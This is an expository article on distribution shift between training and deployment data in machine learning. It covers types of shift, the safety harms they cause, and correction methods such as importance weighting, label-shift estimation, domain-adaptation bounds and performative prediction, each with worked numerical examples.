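# Distribution shift between training data and deployment, and the harms it causes

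## What distribution shift is and how it arises

Distribution shift is a difference between the probability distribution that produced a machine learning model's training data and the distribution that produces the cases people later apply the model to. Researchers call these the training and deployment distributions, or often the source and target distributions. Machine learning fits a rule to examples, and the rule works on new cases only to the extent that they resemble those examples. A model that sorts photographs well in the laboratory can therefore fail on photographs from another camera, country or season, even if its code has no bugs. Such a failure can injure people when the model's output guides a diagnosis or steers a car. A related problem arises even when the two distributions match, because some kinds of case are so rare that the training data contain few or none of them.

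### Risk and the assumption behind training

The setting is supervised learning, in which a developer has examples with known answers. Each example pairs features, written x (the pixels of an image, the entries on a loan form), with a label, written y (the diagnosis, whether the borrower repaid). Capital X and Y stand for the same quantities as random variables, and their joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of features and label. A model is a function h that turns features into a prediction h(x). A loss function L scores how far the prediction lies from the truth. For yes-or-no questions the loss is usually 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for quantities it is often the squared difference. The risk of the model is its expected loss:

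R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

With the 0-or-1 loss, risk is just the error rate.

No developer knows P(X, Y), so no developer can compute the risk. What the developer has is m examples, and training looks for an h that makes the average loss on those examples small. This average is the empirical risk:

R̂(h) = (1/m) · [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

The justification is a result from statistics, cited by Varshney (2016) in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, that the empirical risk converges to the true risk as the number of samples m grows, provided that every sample is drawn independently from the same joint distribution. If the cases in deployment follow a different distribution, the empirical risk still converges to the risk under the training distribution, not to the risk in deployment, and adding more training data from the same source does not correct this.

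The usual way of testing a model does not reveal distribution shift. Developers commonly set aside a random part of their data, train on the rest and report the error on the part they held back. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* that a random split gives both parts the same distribution, so the score estimates performance on new data from that distribution. They distinguish testing from deployment for this reason, and also because the correct labels are available during testing but typically missing in deployment when the model makes a prediction. A rise in errors after deployment may therefore go unnoticed until the outcomes are known.

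### Three types of shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

Here P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the features, and P(X|Y) is the probability of the features given the label. The standard types of shift differ in which factor changes. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) reviewed competing definitions in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* and settled on three types.

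- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and goes to work at night. Brightness and contrast differ, but a pedestrian is still a pedestrian.
- Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. When prevention lowers the rate of an infection, fewer patients have it, yet those who do show the same signs as before, a case that *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses.
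- Concept shift, or concept drift: the relation between features and label changes, in the simplest case P(Y|X) with P(X) constant. Someone looking for work wants emails with job offers, and after finding a post regards the same emails as junk. The messages have not changed, but the right way to sort them has.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) describes concept shift as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to, because it changes P(Y|X), which is what a supervised model estimates.

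Researchers use these names inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found one article that defined covariate shift as a change in P(Y|X), the reverse of the common meaning, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* illustrates label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class. The categories themselves also overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed will generally change P(Y|X) too. For example, if an infection becomes rare, a fever is weaker evidence of it. This differs from concept shift because infected people are still as likely to have a fever as before.

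Moreno-Torres and colleagues therefore link the first two types to the direction of causation. Covariate shift occurs in problems where the features cause the label. Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). A ban on smoking in public changes how many people smoke, but not the risk from a given habit. Label shift occurs in problems where the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. When the direction is not obvious for an image, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) suggests asking whether digitally editing the image would have changed the label. A biopsy result for a skin lesion would stay the same, so the disease causes the appearance, but a doctor's verdict of "suspicious"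 from looking at the same image could change, so in that case the image causes the label. Two projects with identical images may thus face different kinds of shift, depending on how the images were labelled.

Researchers disagree about how often real shifts fit one of the three definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that simultaneous changes in both factors were rarer than the pure types, and considered them impossible to solve. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* (2022) instead conjectures that the different routes to a shift occur together more often than not. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift to their intuitive appeal and computational convenience, and notes criticism that neither assumption is sufficient on its own for common tasks. The three types are best read as idealisations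 that state what a method must assume, and the shift at a given hospital or on a given road may not match any of them.

### What a change of mix does to the numbers

Covariate shift can make a model's predictions worse even though the right answer for each input stays the same. Storkey points out that a model with the true P(Y|X) would predict equally well however P(X) changed. But real models only approximate P(Y|X), and their errors are larger for some inputs than for others, so accuracy can fall when those inputs become more common.

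Suppose a model errs on 5% of the cases in group A and on 30% of those in group B. On a population that is 90% A and 10% B, its error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%.

On a population that is 40% A and 60% B, it is

0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 30% = 20%.

The model and its error rate within each group are the same, and only the proportions of the groups have changed. The 7.5% figure alone is not enough to predict the 20%, but anyone who knows both groups' error rates can calculate the overall error for any mix.

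Training can make this worse because it minimises average error on the training mix. Suppose an alternative model errs on 4% of A and 38% of B, which is one point lower on A and eight points higher on B than the first model. Its error on the 90/10 mix is 7.4%, slightly better than the first model's 7.5%, so empirical risk minimisation would select it. On the 40/60 mix, where B is the majority, its error is 24.4%, compared with 20% for the first model.

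Label shift causes harm in a different way. For example, a test might have 90% sensitivity (it gives an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease) and 90% specificity (it gives no alarm for 90% of people who don't have it). The table shows the test's results for 1,000 people at two levels of prevalence, the share of people who have the disease.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
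| People with the disease | 100 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 8.3% |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |

Half of the alarms are false at 10% prevalence, and eleven out of twelve are false at 1%. The overall error rate, in the last row, is the same in both cases, so a team that monitored only that figure would not notice that doctors no longer had reason to believe the alarms.

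A shift in the proportion of classes also changes the best cut-off between them. Moreno-Torres and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature whose values cluster around −1.5 for one class and 1.5 for the other. When the classes are equally common, the best cut-off is midway, at 0. When one class grows to 80% of cases, the best cut-off moves towards the centre of the rarer class, and a model that keeps the old cut-off makes more mistakes than it would with the new one.

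### How samples come to differ from the cases in use

One cause of distribution shift is selective data collection. James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1977), a working paper whose final version appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, is the classic analysis. Heckman (1990) later defined the problem as sampling by any rule other than simple random sampling from the population of interest. His example was women's wages. A survey records a wage only for women who have jobs, and a woman takes a job if her time is worth more in the market than at home. An equation fitted to the recorded wages therefore mixes up what determines pay with what determines who works. In Heckman's model, each wage has a part that the features explain and an unexplained remainder, and it enters the data only if a second quantity, the inclination to work, exceeds zero. If the remainder correlates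 with the unexplained part of that inclination, the remainder's average among working women is not zero, and the regression in effect leaves out a variable. Features that do not influence pay can then seem to do so. For example, having children affects whether a woman works, so it may appear to lower her wage.

Heckman corrected for selection by estimating each person's chance of being selected and adding a term computed from it to the regression. The method assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution. Selective collection can bias some relationships in a dataset more than others. When Heckman applied his method to women aged 30 to 44 from a 1967 survey, he found important selection bias in the estimates of labour supply but little evidence of it in the estimates of hourly wages.

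Moreno-Torres and colleagues explain that the type of shift depends on what determines selection. If selection depends on neither the features nor the label, the sample is smaller but there is no shift. Selection that depends only on the features can cause covariate shift, selection that depends only on the label can cause label shift, and selection that depends on both can cause any type. For example, lenders see repayment outcomes only for applicants they accepted, so a new credit model has no outcomes for those the old model rejected. Because lenders keep the rejected applications, they can estimate the chance of acceptance and reweight the data accordingly, but not for kinds of applicants the old model always rejected.

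Sometimes developers skew the sample on purpose. If only 1% of transactions are fraudulent, they may discard most of the legitimate ones until the classes balance, because learning from the full stream would take too much computation. Storkey treats this as label shift by design. The shift is easy to correct if developers remember to do it. If a model trained on the balanced data assigns a transaction a 50% chance of being fraudulent, the chance in the real stream is 1%, so a user who relies on the uncorrected figure will greatly overestimate the risk.

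A model may also move to another place or population. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025) describes models that performed worse when they moved between institutions. In the test data from Duke, which also supplied the training data, 36 of 78 cases were malignant (46%), compared with 27 of 103 (26%) at Emory and 447 of 449 in a dataset from iCAD. The Emory patients were younger than those at Duke, and the iCAD patients were older. The study concludes that a change in the data distributions likely caused the drop, since all its models were affected similarly. That inference is reasonable, but age and prevalence both differed between the datasets, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) argues that the prevalence of a disease's causes varies from site to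 site. If the same diagnosis has different causes in two cities, its typical signs may also differ, in which case P(X|Y) does not stay fixed as label shift assumes.

Distribution shift can also arise over time, even if the model stays in the same setting. Spam filters are the standard example, and Storkey mentions network intrusion detection software trained on four-year-old data. In both cases, adversaries try to evade the classifier. Moreno-Torres and colleagues observe that they can alter the deployment distribution in any way that helps them do so, which means they can target the model's weak points. Shift also occurs without adversaries. A classifier trained on satellite images from one season makes errors in the next because the vegetation looks different. Gruber and colleagues note that a model can also cause shift itself if people change their behaviour in response to its predictions.

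The fourth source of distribution shift is differences in instruments and processing, which can change the data even when the world it describes stays the same. A review of AI in ear medicine, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Otology* (2024), lists radiation dose, slice thickness and the reconstruction setting called the kernel among the ways scans differ between institutions. For models that use other medical data, *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in how staff code diagnoses and in the machines that sequence genes as sources of shift.

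The way labels are assigned can also differ between training and deployment. Gruber and colleagues discuss occupation coding, in which experts read a short description of someone's job and assign it to a category. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of cases, compared with about 71% within one institute and 84% within another. Coders evidently pick up unwritten local rules, so the correct category for the same text can depend on the institute. A model trained on one institute's labels and used in another would face concept shift, even though the jobs are the same.

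Several of these causes can occur together. Moving a model to a new hospital, for instance, can change the patients, the scanners and the record-keeping habits at once. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* warns that finding no difference between two datasets in their predictors or their outcomes does not establish that there is no shift. For example, two offices could receive identical texts and assign each category equally often, yet assign the categories to different texts.

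### When a shift becomes a safety problem

Most prediction errors harm nobody, so a rise in the error rate is not necessarily dangerous. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, proposed a way to tell when it is, defining safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful outcomes. They took this definition from safety engineering, where Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, had surveyed 24 principles and argued that the distinction between risk and uncertainty makes sense of important aspects of them.

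Risk is the expected loss when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, so more or better information could in principle reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in an outcome that remains however many similar cases one collects. A gambler who does not know whether a die is loaded faces both kinds. A thousand rolls would largely settle whether it is loaded, but if it is fair, they would not help him predict the next roll. Gruber and colleagues add that the boundary between the two kinds depends on what one measures, because the roll itself would become predictable if the die's starting position and every rotation were recorded. Uncertainty about whether next year's patients will resemble last year's is epistemic, because there is a fact of the matter that the developer does not know.

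An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity exceeds some threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh place surgical robots, self-driving cars, and parole and loan decisions above it. They leave out misdirected advertisements and overly strict spam filters because they regard the effects on a person's life as delayed and hypothetical. They acknowledge that where the threshold lies is a social judgement, since the public tolerates far more deaths from cars than from airliners. The ordinary loss function has no such threshold. It measures only the distance between prediction and truth, so a missed tumour and a mislabelled holiday photograph each add a loss of 1.

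Their main criticism is that minimising empirical risk addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty. They find four gaps. First, the training samples may come from a different distribution than the cases in use. Second, and worse, it may be impossible to know which distribution the samples came from, so techniques that correct for a known shift cannot be used. Third, even samples from the right distribution may be absent from large regions where cases are rare, and there the model's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the learning method.

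Varshney and Alemzadeh had encountered several of these at once in a project to predict which IBM employees would resign within six months. The training data labelled everyone still at the company as a non-leaver, including people who were about to leave. Some of the most predictive features reflected contracts that required staff to stay for a fixed time after IBM bought their firm, a pattern that would not recur. The team noticed this only because it had insisted on a model that people could read. The data might also contain only one employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without promotion, leaving the model no similar cases to learn from. The team had a person inspect rare cases like this.

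The remaining gap comes from the limited number of cases, not from where the data came from. Risk is an average over infinitely many cases, but a clinic sees only a finite number. Varshney and Alemzadeh call the average loss on those cases the operational risk, and it can be much larger than the true risk even for the best possible model. If the true error rate is 1% and a clinic has 50 patients, the chance of no errors is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, and the chance of exactly one is 50 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴⁹, or 30.6%. That leaves about a 9% chance of two or more errors, so about one such clinic in eleven would see an error rate of 4% or higher by chance alone. Over 5,000 patients, an error rate of 4% would be practically impossible.

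Strictly speaking, this differs from missing knowledge, since anyone who knows the 1% can calculate the 9%. Knowledge is missing when someone has to infer the true error rate from a short record. Varshney observes that the uses with the gravest consequences tend to involve few predictions, while web portals can measure their performance over millions of clicks. A hospital that tries a model on 50 patients and sees no mistakes may overestimate how much it has learned, because a model with a true error rate of 5% would make no mistakes in such a trial about 8% of the time.

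## Correcting for a shift that can be measured

Developers can correct some distribution shifts if they have data from deployment, though these data often lack labels. A hospital, for example, stores this week's X-rays before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. Unlabelled inputs are enough to correct for covariate shift or label shift if the developer knows which of the two has happened and the training data include examples of every kind of case.

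### Weighting the training examples

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by counting some training examples more than others. The standard reference is Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Write p(x) for the probability of an input x in training and q(x) for its probability in deployment. Since P(y|x) is the same in both, the deployment risk is

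Σ q(x) · P(y|x) · L(h(x), y) = Σ p(x) · P(y|x) · [q(x) / p(x)] · L(h(x), y)

where the sums run over all combinations of x and y. (For continuous features, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums.) The right-hand side is an average over the training distribution, with a factor w(x) = q(x)/p(x) on each loss. This factor is the importance weight. A developer can therefore estimate the deployment risk from m training examples as

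(1/m) · [w(x₁) · L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + w(xₘ) · L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

and can train a model by minimising this sum instead of the ordinary empirical risk.

The model discussed earlier errs on 5% of group A and 30% of group B, with a 90/10 mix in training and a 40/60 mix in deployment. Each A example gets a weight of 0.4/0.9 = 0.44, and each B example gets 0.6/0.1 = 6. Among 1,000 training examples, the model makes 45 errors on A and 30 on B, so its weighted error rate is (45 × 0.44 + 30 × 6)/1,000 = 20%, the correct figure for deployment. The alternative model, which ordinary training selected, has a weighted error rate of 24.4%, so weighted training selects the first model instead.

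Weighting does not always help. Shimodaira proved that, as the sample grows, the density ratio is the best weight when no model in the chosen family can represent the true relation. If some model can, equal weights are best, and for moderate samples the best weights lie in between. Large neural networks can often fit their training data almost perfectly. If a network has zero loss on every training example, the weighted sum of its losses is also zero whatever the weights are, so weighting gives no reason to prefer one such network over another.

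### What weighting costs

The weighted estimate is right on average, but it depends heavily on a few examples. One more error on B raises the estimated error rate by 0.6 percentage points, and one more error on A raises it by only 0.04. A common measure of the loss of information is the effective sample size:

(w₁ + … + wₘ)² / (w₁² + … + wₘ²)

In the example this is 1,000² / (900 × 0.44² + 100 × 6²), or about 265. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how far a weighted error rate is likely to stray from its true value by chance. For these weights, the limit is the same as for 265 equally weighted examples. The effective sample size falls quickly as B gets rarer. If only one training example in 1,000 came from B, its weight would be 600 and the effective sample size would be less than 3.

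If B is absent from training, its weight is 0.6/0, which is undefined, and no correction exists. In general, the training distribution must cover the entire support of the deployment distribution, meaning every case that can occur in deployment, as Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009) state in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*. Adil and Błasiok (2025) point out in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* that if the two supports do not overlap, the problem is impossible even for someone who knows both densities exactly, because the training data contain no information about the right answers in deployment.

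A developer might at least notice the gap, since correct weights average 1 over the training data. With B missing, every A example would have a weight of 0.4, so the average would also be 0.4, showing that 60% of deployment cases had no counterpart in training. However, to avoid extreme weights, some estimation methods that Kouw and Loog (2018) describe in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* force the average to be close to 1. Such a method would give each A example a weight near 1 and return an error rate of 5%, however badly the model did on B.

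Weighting can fail even when every value that can occur in deployment can also occur in training. In an example from Kouw and Loog, a single feature is normally distributed with mean 0 in both training and deployment, but its variance is 1 in training and larger in deployment. If the deployment variance exceeds 2, the variance of the weights is infinite. One training example is then likely to get a huge weight while the rest get almost none, so the resulting model depends on that one example.

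Researchers have several ways to tame the weights:

- Flattening raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1, an option that *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces to Shimodaira.
- The relative density ratio, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses, is q/(αq + (1 − α)p) for some α between 0 and 1. It can never exceed 1/α.
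- Clipping replaces extreme weights with less extreme ones. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026), a study of anomaly detection, clips at the 5th and 95th percentiles.
- Adil and Błasiok discard every example whose estimated weight exceeds a threshold.

All of these reduce the influence of examples that are rare in training and common in deployment, which the correction was supposed to emphasise. Suppose the developer in the two-group example flattens the weights by taking square roots, which gives 0.67 for A and 2.45 for B. The effective sample size rises from 265 to 714, but the weighted data now resemble a 71/29 mix instead of 40/60, and the estimated error rate is about 12%, while the true rate is 20%. The flattened weights still select the better of the two models, so they may be good enough for training, but the error estimate is too low to use for telling a hospital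 how often the model will be wrong.

### Estimating the weights

In practice nobody knows p(x) or q(x), and estimating the density of something as complex as an image can take an impractical number of samples. Bickel and colleagues derive the ratio without estimating either density. The developer pools the training and deployment inputs and trains a classifier to tell which set each input came from. If c(x) is the classifier's probability that x came from deployment, then

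w(x) = [c(x) / (1 − c(x))] · (number of training inputs / number of deployment inputs)

In the two-group example, pooling 1,000 inputs from each source gives 900 A cases from training and 400 from deployment. For A, c is therefore 400/1,300 and the formula gives 0.44. For B, c is 600/700 and the formula gives 6, and neither calculation requires deployment labels.

The theory behind this popular method is thin. Adil and Błasiok wrote in 2025 that no end-to-end guarantee existed for it. They supplied one for logistic regression, provided that both distributions belong to the same exponential family (a class that includes the normal distributions). The number of samples in their guarantee grows with 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies that number by 256. Far fewer samples may be enough, but the guarantee offers little reassurance. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation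 and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the developer knows the ratio exactly.

A classifier that separates the two sets too well is also a problem. Suppose a hospital switches to a scanner that leaves a faint noise pattern on every image. The classifier could recognise the pattern and assign each training image a probability near 0 of coming from deployment, so all the weights would be near 0, even if the noise was irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions telescoping, a remedy for distributions that are too far apart to compare in one step. It places intermediate distributions between the two, estimates the ratio between each pair of neighbours and multiplies the results. This makes the ratio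 easier to estimate but cannot make up for missing training examples.

Researchers also apply weighting to large language models. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls importance weighting one of the most common and portable ways to address shift, and notes that researchers often combine it with a model of the outcomes in a "doubly robust" estimator, which is less sensitive to mistakes in either part. The paper studies variables that the weights leave out. For instance, a developer might match the topics and lengths of users' prompts but have no record of the users' expertise. If expertise affects which answers are good, the reweighted data will still differ from deployment in a way that matters. The paper derives bounds on a model's performance from the strength of the omitted variables. These bounds are useful, but a developer who never recorded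 a variable will have trouble estimating its strength.

### Correcting label shift with a confusion matrix

Under label shift the weight depends on the label, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), and a developer without deployment labels cannot count how often each label occurs in deployment. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) estimate these frequencies from the model's own predictions in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. In their hypothetical example, 0.1% of the cases in a pneumonia model's training data are positive, but in January the model suddenly flags 5% of patients. The true rate could be even higher, because a model trained on so few positive cases may miss uncertain ones.

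Let ŷ be the model's prediction. Because P(X|Y) stays the same under label shift, the model confuses the classes at the same rates as before, so

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ, y) · w(y)

where the sum runs over the labels y. The left side is how often the model predicts ŷ in deployment, which anyone can count. The quantities p(ŷ, y) form the confusion matrix C, which records how often each prediction goes with each true label on labelled training data that the developer held back. With k classes there are k equations for k unknown weights. If μ is the list of prediction frequencies in deployment, the solution is w = C⁻¹μ.

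For example, at a prevalence π, the screening test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has an alarm rate of 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), or 0.1 + 0.8π. The training data had a prevalence of 10% and an alarm rate of 18%. If the clinic now counts 108 alarms among 1,000 patients, π must be 1%. The developer can then retrain the model with weights of 0.01/0.1 = 0.1 for people with the disease and 0.99/0.9 = 1.1 for everyone else.

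The method works even if the model is inaccurate, as long as its predictions carry some information about every class. A test that gave an alarm for half of the sick and half of the healthy would have a 50% alarm rate at any prevalence, so C would have no inverse and the method would fail. Lipton and colleagues also require every class in deployment to appear in training. Small samples can produce negative estimates: the clinic could easily see 95 alarms instead of 108 by chance, which would give an estimated prevalence of −0.6%. A negative weight would reward the model for errors on that class, so Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero. They also warn that correcting when no shift has occurred can damage a good classifier, and propose first testing whether the distribution of predictions has changed.

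The theory is less developed for continuous outcomes. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) analyses how errors in the estimated ratio carry over into a weighted regression.

The choice between assuming label shift and assuming covariate shift can matter more than any of these details. Suppose the clinic has only the 1,000 test results. Under label shift, 108 alarms mean that about 10 patients are ill. Under covariate shift, P(Y|X) is constant, so half of the patients with an alarm are ill, as in training, along with 1.2% of the others, which makes about 65 patients. The unlabelled data are consistent with both answers, so the clinic can choose between them only by knowing how the disease and the test work. With richer inputs, such as images, Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training inputs by the estimated label weights and testing whether they match the deployment inputs. A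 mismatch is evidence against label shift. Covariate shift has no equivalent test, because the training inputs can be reweighted to match any deployment distribution that they cover.

### A bound on the deployment error

Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) stays the same. Ben-David and colleagues did without this assumption and asked how bad the deployment error of a classifier could be. Leaving out a term for the limited number of unlabelled samples, their answer is

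deployment error ≤ training error + ½d + λ

Training error here means the true error rate under the training distribution. The divergence d measures how much the inputs differ between training and deployment, relative to the class of models under consideration, such as all linear classifiers. It is twice the largest change, between training and deployment, in how often any two models in the class disagree. The term λ is the smallest sum of training and deployment error that a single model in the class can achieve, and h* is the model that achieves it.

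The proof starts from the fact that a model h's error rate in deployment is at most h*'s error rate there plus the rate at which h and h* disagree. Their disagreement rate in deployment exceeds their rate in training by at most ½d. In training, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their training error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

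The bound is often too loose to forecast deployment error. Suppose that in the two-group example some pair of models agrees on all of A and disagrees on all of B. Their disagreement rate rises from 10% to 60%, so ½d is 50 percentage points. If the best joint model is the one with error rates of 7.5% and 20%, λ is the sum of those rates, 27.5%. The bound for that model is 7.5% + 50% + 27.5% = 85%, while its true deployment error is 20%.

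Ben-David and colleagues estimated the divergence by training a classifier to separate the two sets of inputs, much as in density-ratio estimation. The harder the sets are to separate, the smaller the divergence. This method gives only a lower bound on d, while a guarantee needs an upper bound, which is computationally intractable for linear classifiers. They tested the method on Amazon reviews. They trained models to tell positive from negative reviews of books, DVDs, electronics or kitchen goods, then applied them to reviews of clothing. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was above one half, so the bound on the error was too loose to be useful. Models trained on more distant product categories did make more errors, in line with the bound.

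They treated λ as negligible in this experiment because words of praise and complaint mean much the same for any product. In general, λ cannot be measured without deployment labels, since it includes the deployment error of h*. As they remark, a developer with enough labelled deployment data to estimate λ would not need to adapt a model from elsewhere. Under concept shift, unlabelled data can also wrongly suggest that a model still works. If job offers make up 20% of the former job seeker's emails both before and after the change of mind, the divergence is zero, but a filter that was perfect before is now wrong 20% of the time, and all of that error is in λ. Later work has not removed the difficulty, since most of the bounds that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) collect in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* also contain a term that no one can estimate from the available data.

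A modest number of deployment labels can be more useful than a large amount of other data. Ben-David and colleagues calculated that, for a model with 1,600 word features and a total divergence of 0.715, the error bound is lowest when the other product categories are ignored entirely once there are 3,130 labelled reviews from the deployment category. In their experiments, too, training data from elsewhere stopped helping once there were enough labels from deployment.

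### Making the two domains look alike

The bound suggests transforming the inputs into features for which the training error is low and the two domains are hard to tell apart. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already argued in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that a good representation of the features is crucial. Some later methods train a network against a second network that is trained to tell the domains apart. Others match the averages and variances of the features across the two domains. These methods reduce d, but λ also depends on the features, and a developer without deployment labels cannot see whether λ has increased.

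*Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) gives an example with one feature. One class centres on −2 and the other on +2, both with variance 1, and the classes are equally common in training. A cut-off at 0 misclassifies about 2% of cases. In deployment, the class at −2 makes up seven eighths of the cases, which moves the overall mean from 0 to −1.5, but the same cut-off still misclassifies only about 2%. An alignment method that restores the mean to 0 adds 1.5 to every case. The larger class then centres on −0.5, and so many of its members fall above the cut-off that the error rate rises to about 27%. Alignment also raises λ, the lowest sum of training and deployment error that any one classifier can achieve, from about 4% to about 14% for classifiers with a single cut-off.

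Burns and Steinhardt also tested a widely used method called adaptive batch normalisation. Many image networks rescale their internal signals using averages and variances recorded during training, and this method replaces those with values from the deployment images. The table shows some of the accuracies they report. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, ImageNet is a larger collection, and ImageNetV2 is an attempt to collect ImageNet again by the same procedure.

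| Test images | Original model | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and similar corruptions | 72.3% | 83.6% |
| ImageNet with the same kinds of corruption | 38.1% | 46.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 63.2% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, unaltered | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with a wide black border | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| TinyImageNet with a wide black border | 22.6% | 11.8% |

Alignment helped substantially when noise or blur affected the whole image. The black border changed the overall average, and the method rescaled the intact centre of the picture to compensate. The small losses on unaltered CIFAR-10 and on ImageNetV2 arose because the developers had cropped images differently in training and in testing. Both losses disappeared when the researchers cropped the deployment images as in training while measuring the new averages. When they applied the method to corrupted CIFAR-10 images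 from only one class, an extreme label shift, accuracy fell below 50%. Leaving the last 16 of the network's 37 normalisation layers unchanged prevented most of that loss, probably because the later layers represent the classes themselves.

Burns and Steinhardt conclude that the method works when the shift changes the signals in roughly the same way across all images and all parts of each image, and that this condition may be hard to check in practice. They also question whether the bound justifies alignment. A very flexible class of networks might contain a model that is perfect in both domains, which would make λ zero. But such a class also contains models that disagree in almost any pattern, so d can be large enough to make the bound uninformative.

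## What theory allows when the deployment distribution is unknown

Importance weighting and the other corrections for a measured shift need samples from both training and deployment, but developers often have only one of the two. Better records or more money can remove some of the obstacles to getting the missing samples, but others would remain however much a developer spent.

Sometimes the training data are unknown. Most developers of large language models do not disclose what they trained on, so a hospital that licenses such a model cannot compare its own records with the training data. The developer could remove this practical limit by disclosing the data, although nobody can reconstruct the origin of old data if no one recorded it. Even without the training data, the hospital can label some of its own cases and measure the model's error on them directly.

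More often, the deployment cases are missing because they haven't happened yet. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a self-driving car trained on San Francisco's roads that then encounters snow in Boston. This limit is practical for engineers who plan for Boston, since they can collect winter data, but it is a limit in principle for situations that nobody anticipates. Rudner and Toner consider it impossible in most cases to foresee every kind of shift.

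An adversary makes the problem harder because the deployment cases may depend on the model. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues point out in *Beyond Perturbations* (2020) that a spammer who finds one image that a filter misclassifies can send it repeatedly. The filter's error rate then approaches 100%, even if it was 1% on ordinary images. Estimating the spammer's distribution in advance would not help, since the spammer can respond to any model built from that estimate.

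### When a model changes its own data

A model can also shift the distribution without any adversary. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges higher interest to applicants with a high predicted risk, which makes them more likely to default. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk is the expected loss under that distribution:

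PR(θ) = E[L(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) follows D(θ)

Ordinary training varies θ and holds the distribution fixed, but here the two change together.

In a version of the paper's coin-flipping example adapted to the bank, a group of applicants has a default rate of 70% when the bank predicts a 50% risk for everyone, and each additional 10 points of predicted risk raises the true rate by 2 points. A model trained on the original data predicts 70%, but using it raises the rate to 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, and the rate rises to 74.8%. Retraining converges on a prediction of 75%, which produces a default rate of exactly 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

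The stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. With squared loss, the stable prediction of 75% gives an expected loss of 0.1875. Predicting 83.3% raises the true default rate to 76.7% and gives the minimum loss, 0.1833. The bank's best model by this measure overstates the risk, because doing so makes outcomes easier to predict and the loss function does not count the extra defaults.

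Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a unique stable model under three conditions. The gradient of the loss must change at a rate of at most β, the loss must curve upwards by at least γ, and a unit change in the parameters must move the distribution by at most ε, where ε < γ/β. Each round of retraining then reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of its previous value. Without such conditions, retraining can cycle between models without converging. For example, if drivers avoid a road when a jam is forecast and crowd onto it otherwise, a model that learns from yesterday's traffic will be wrong every day.

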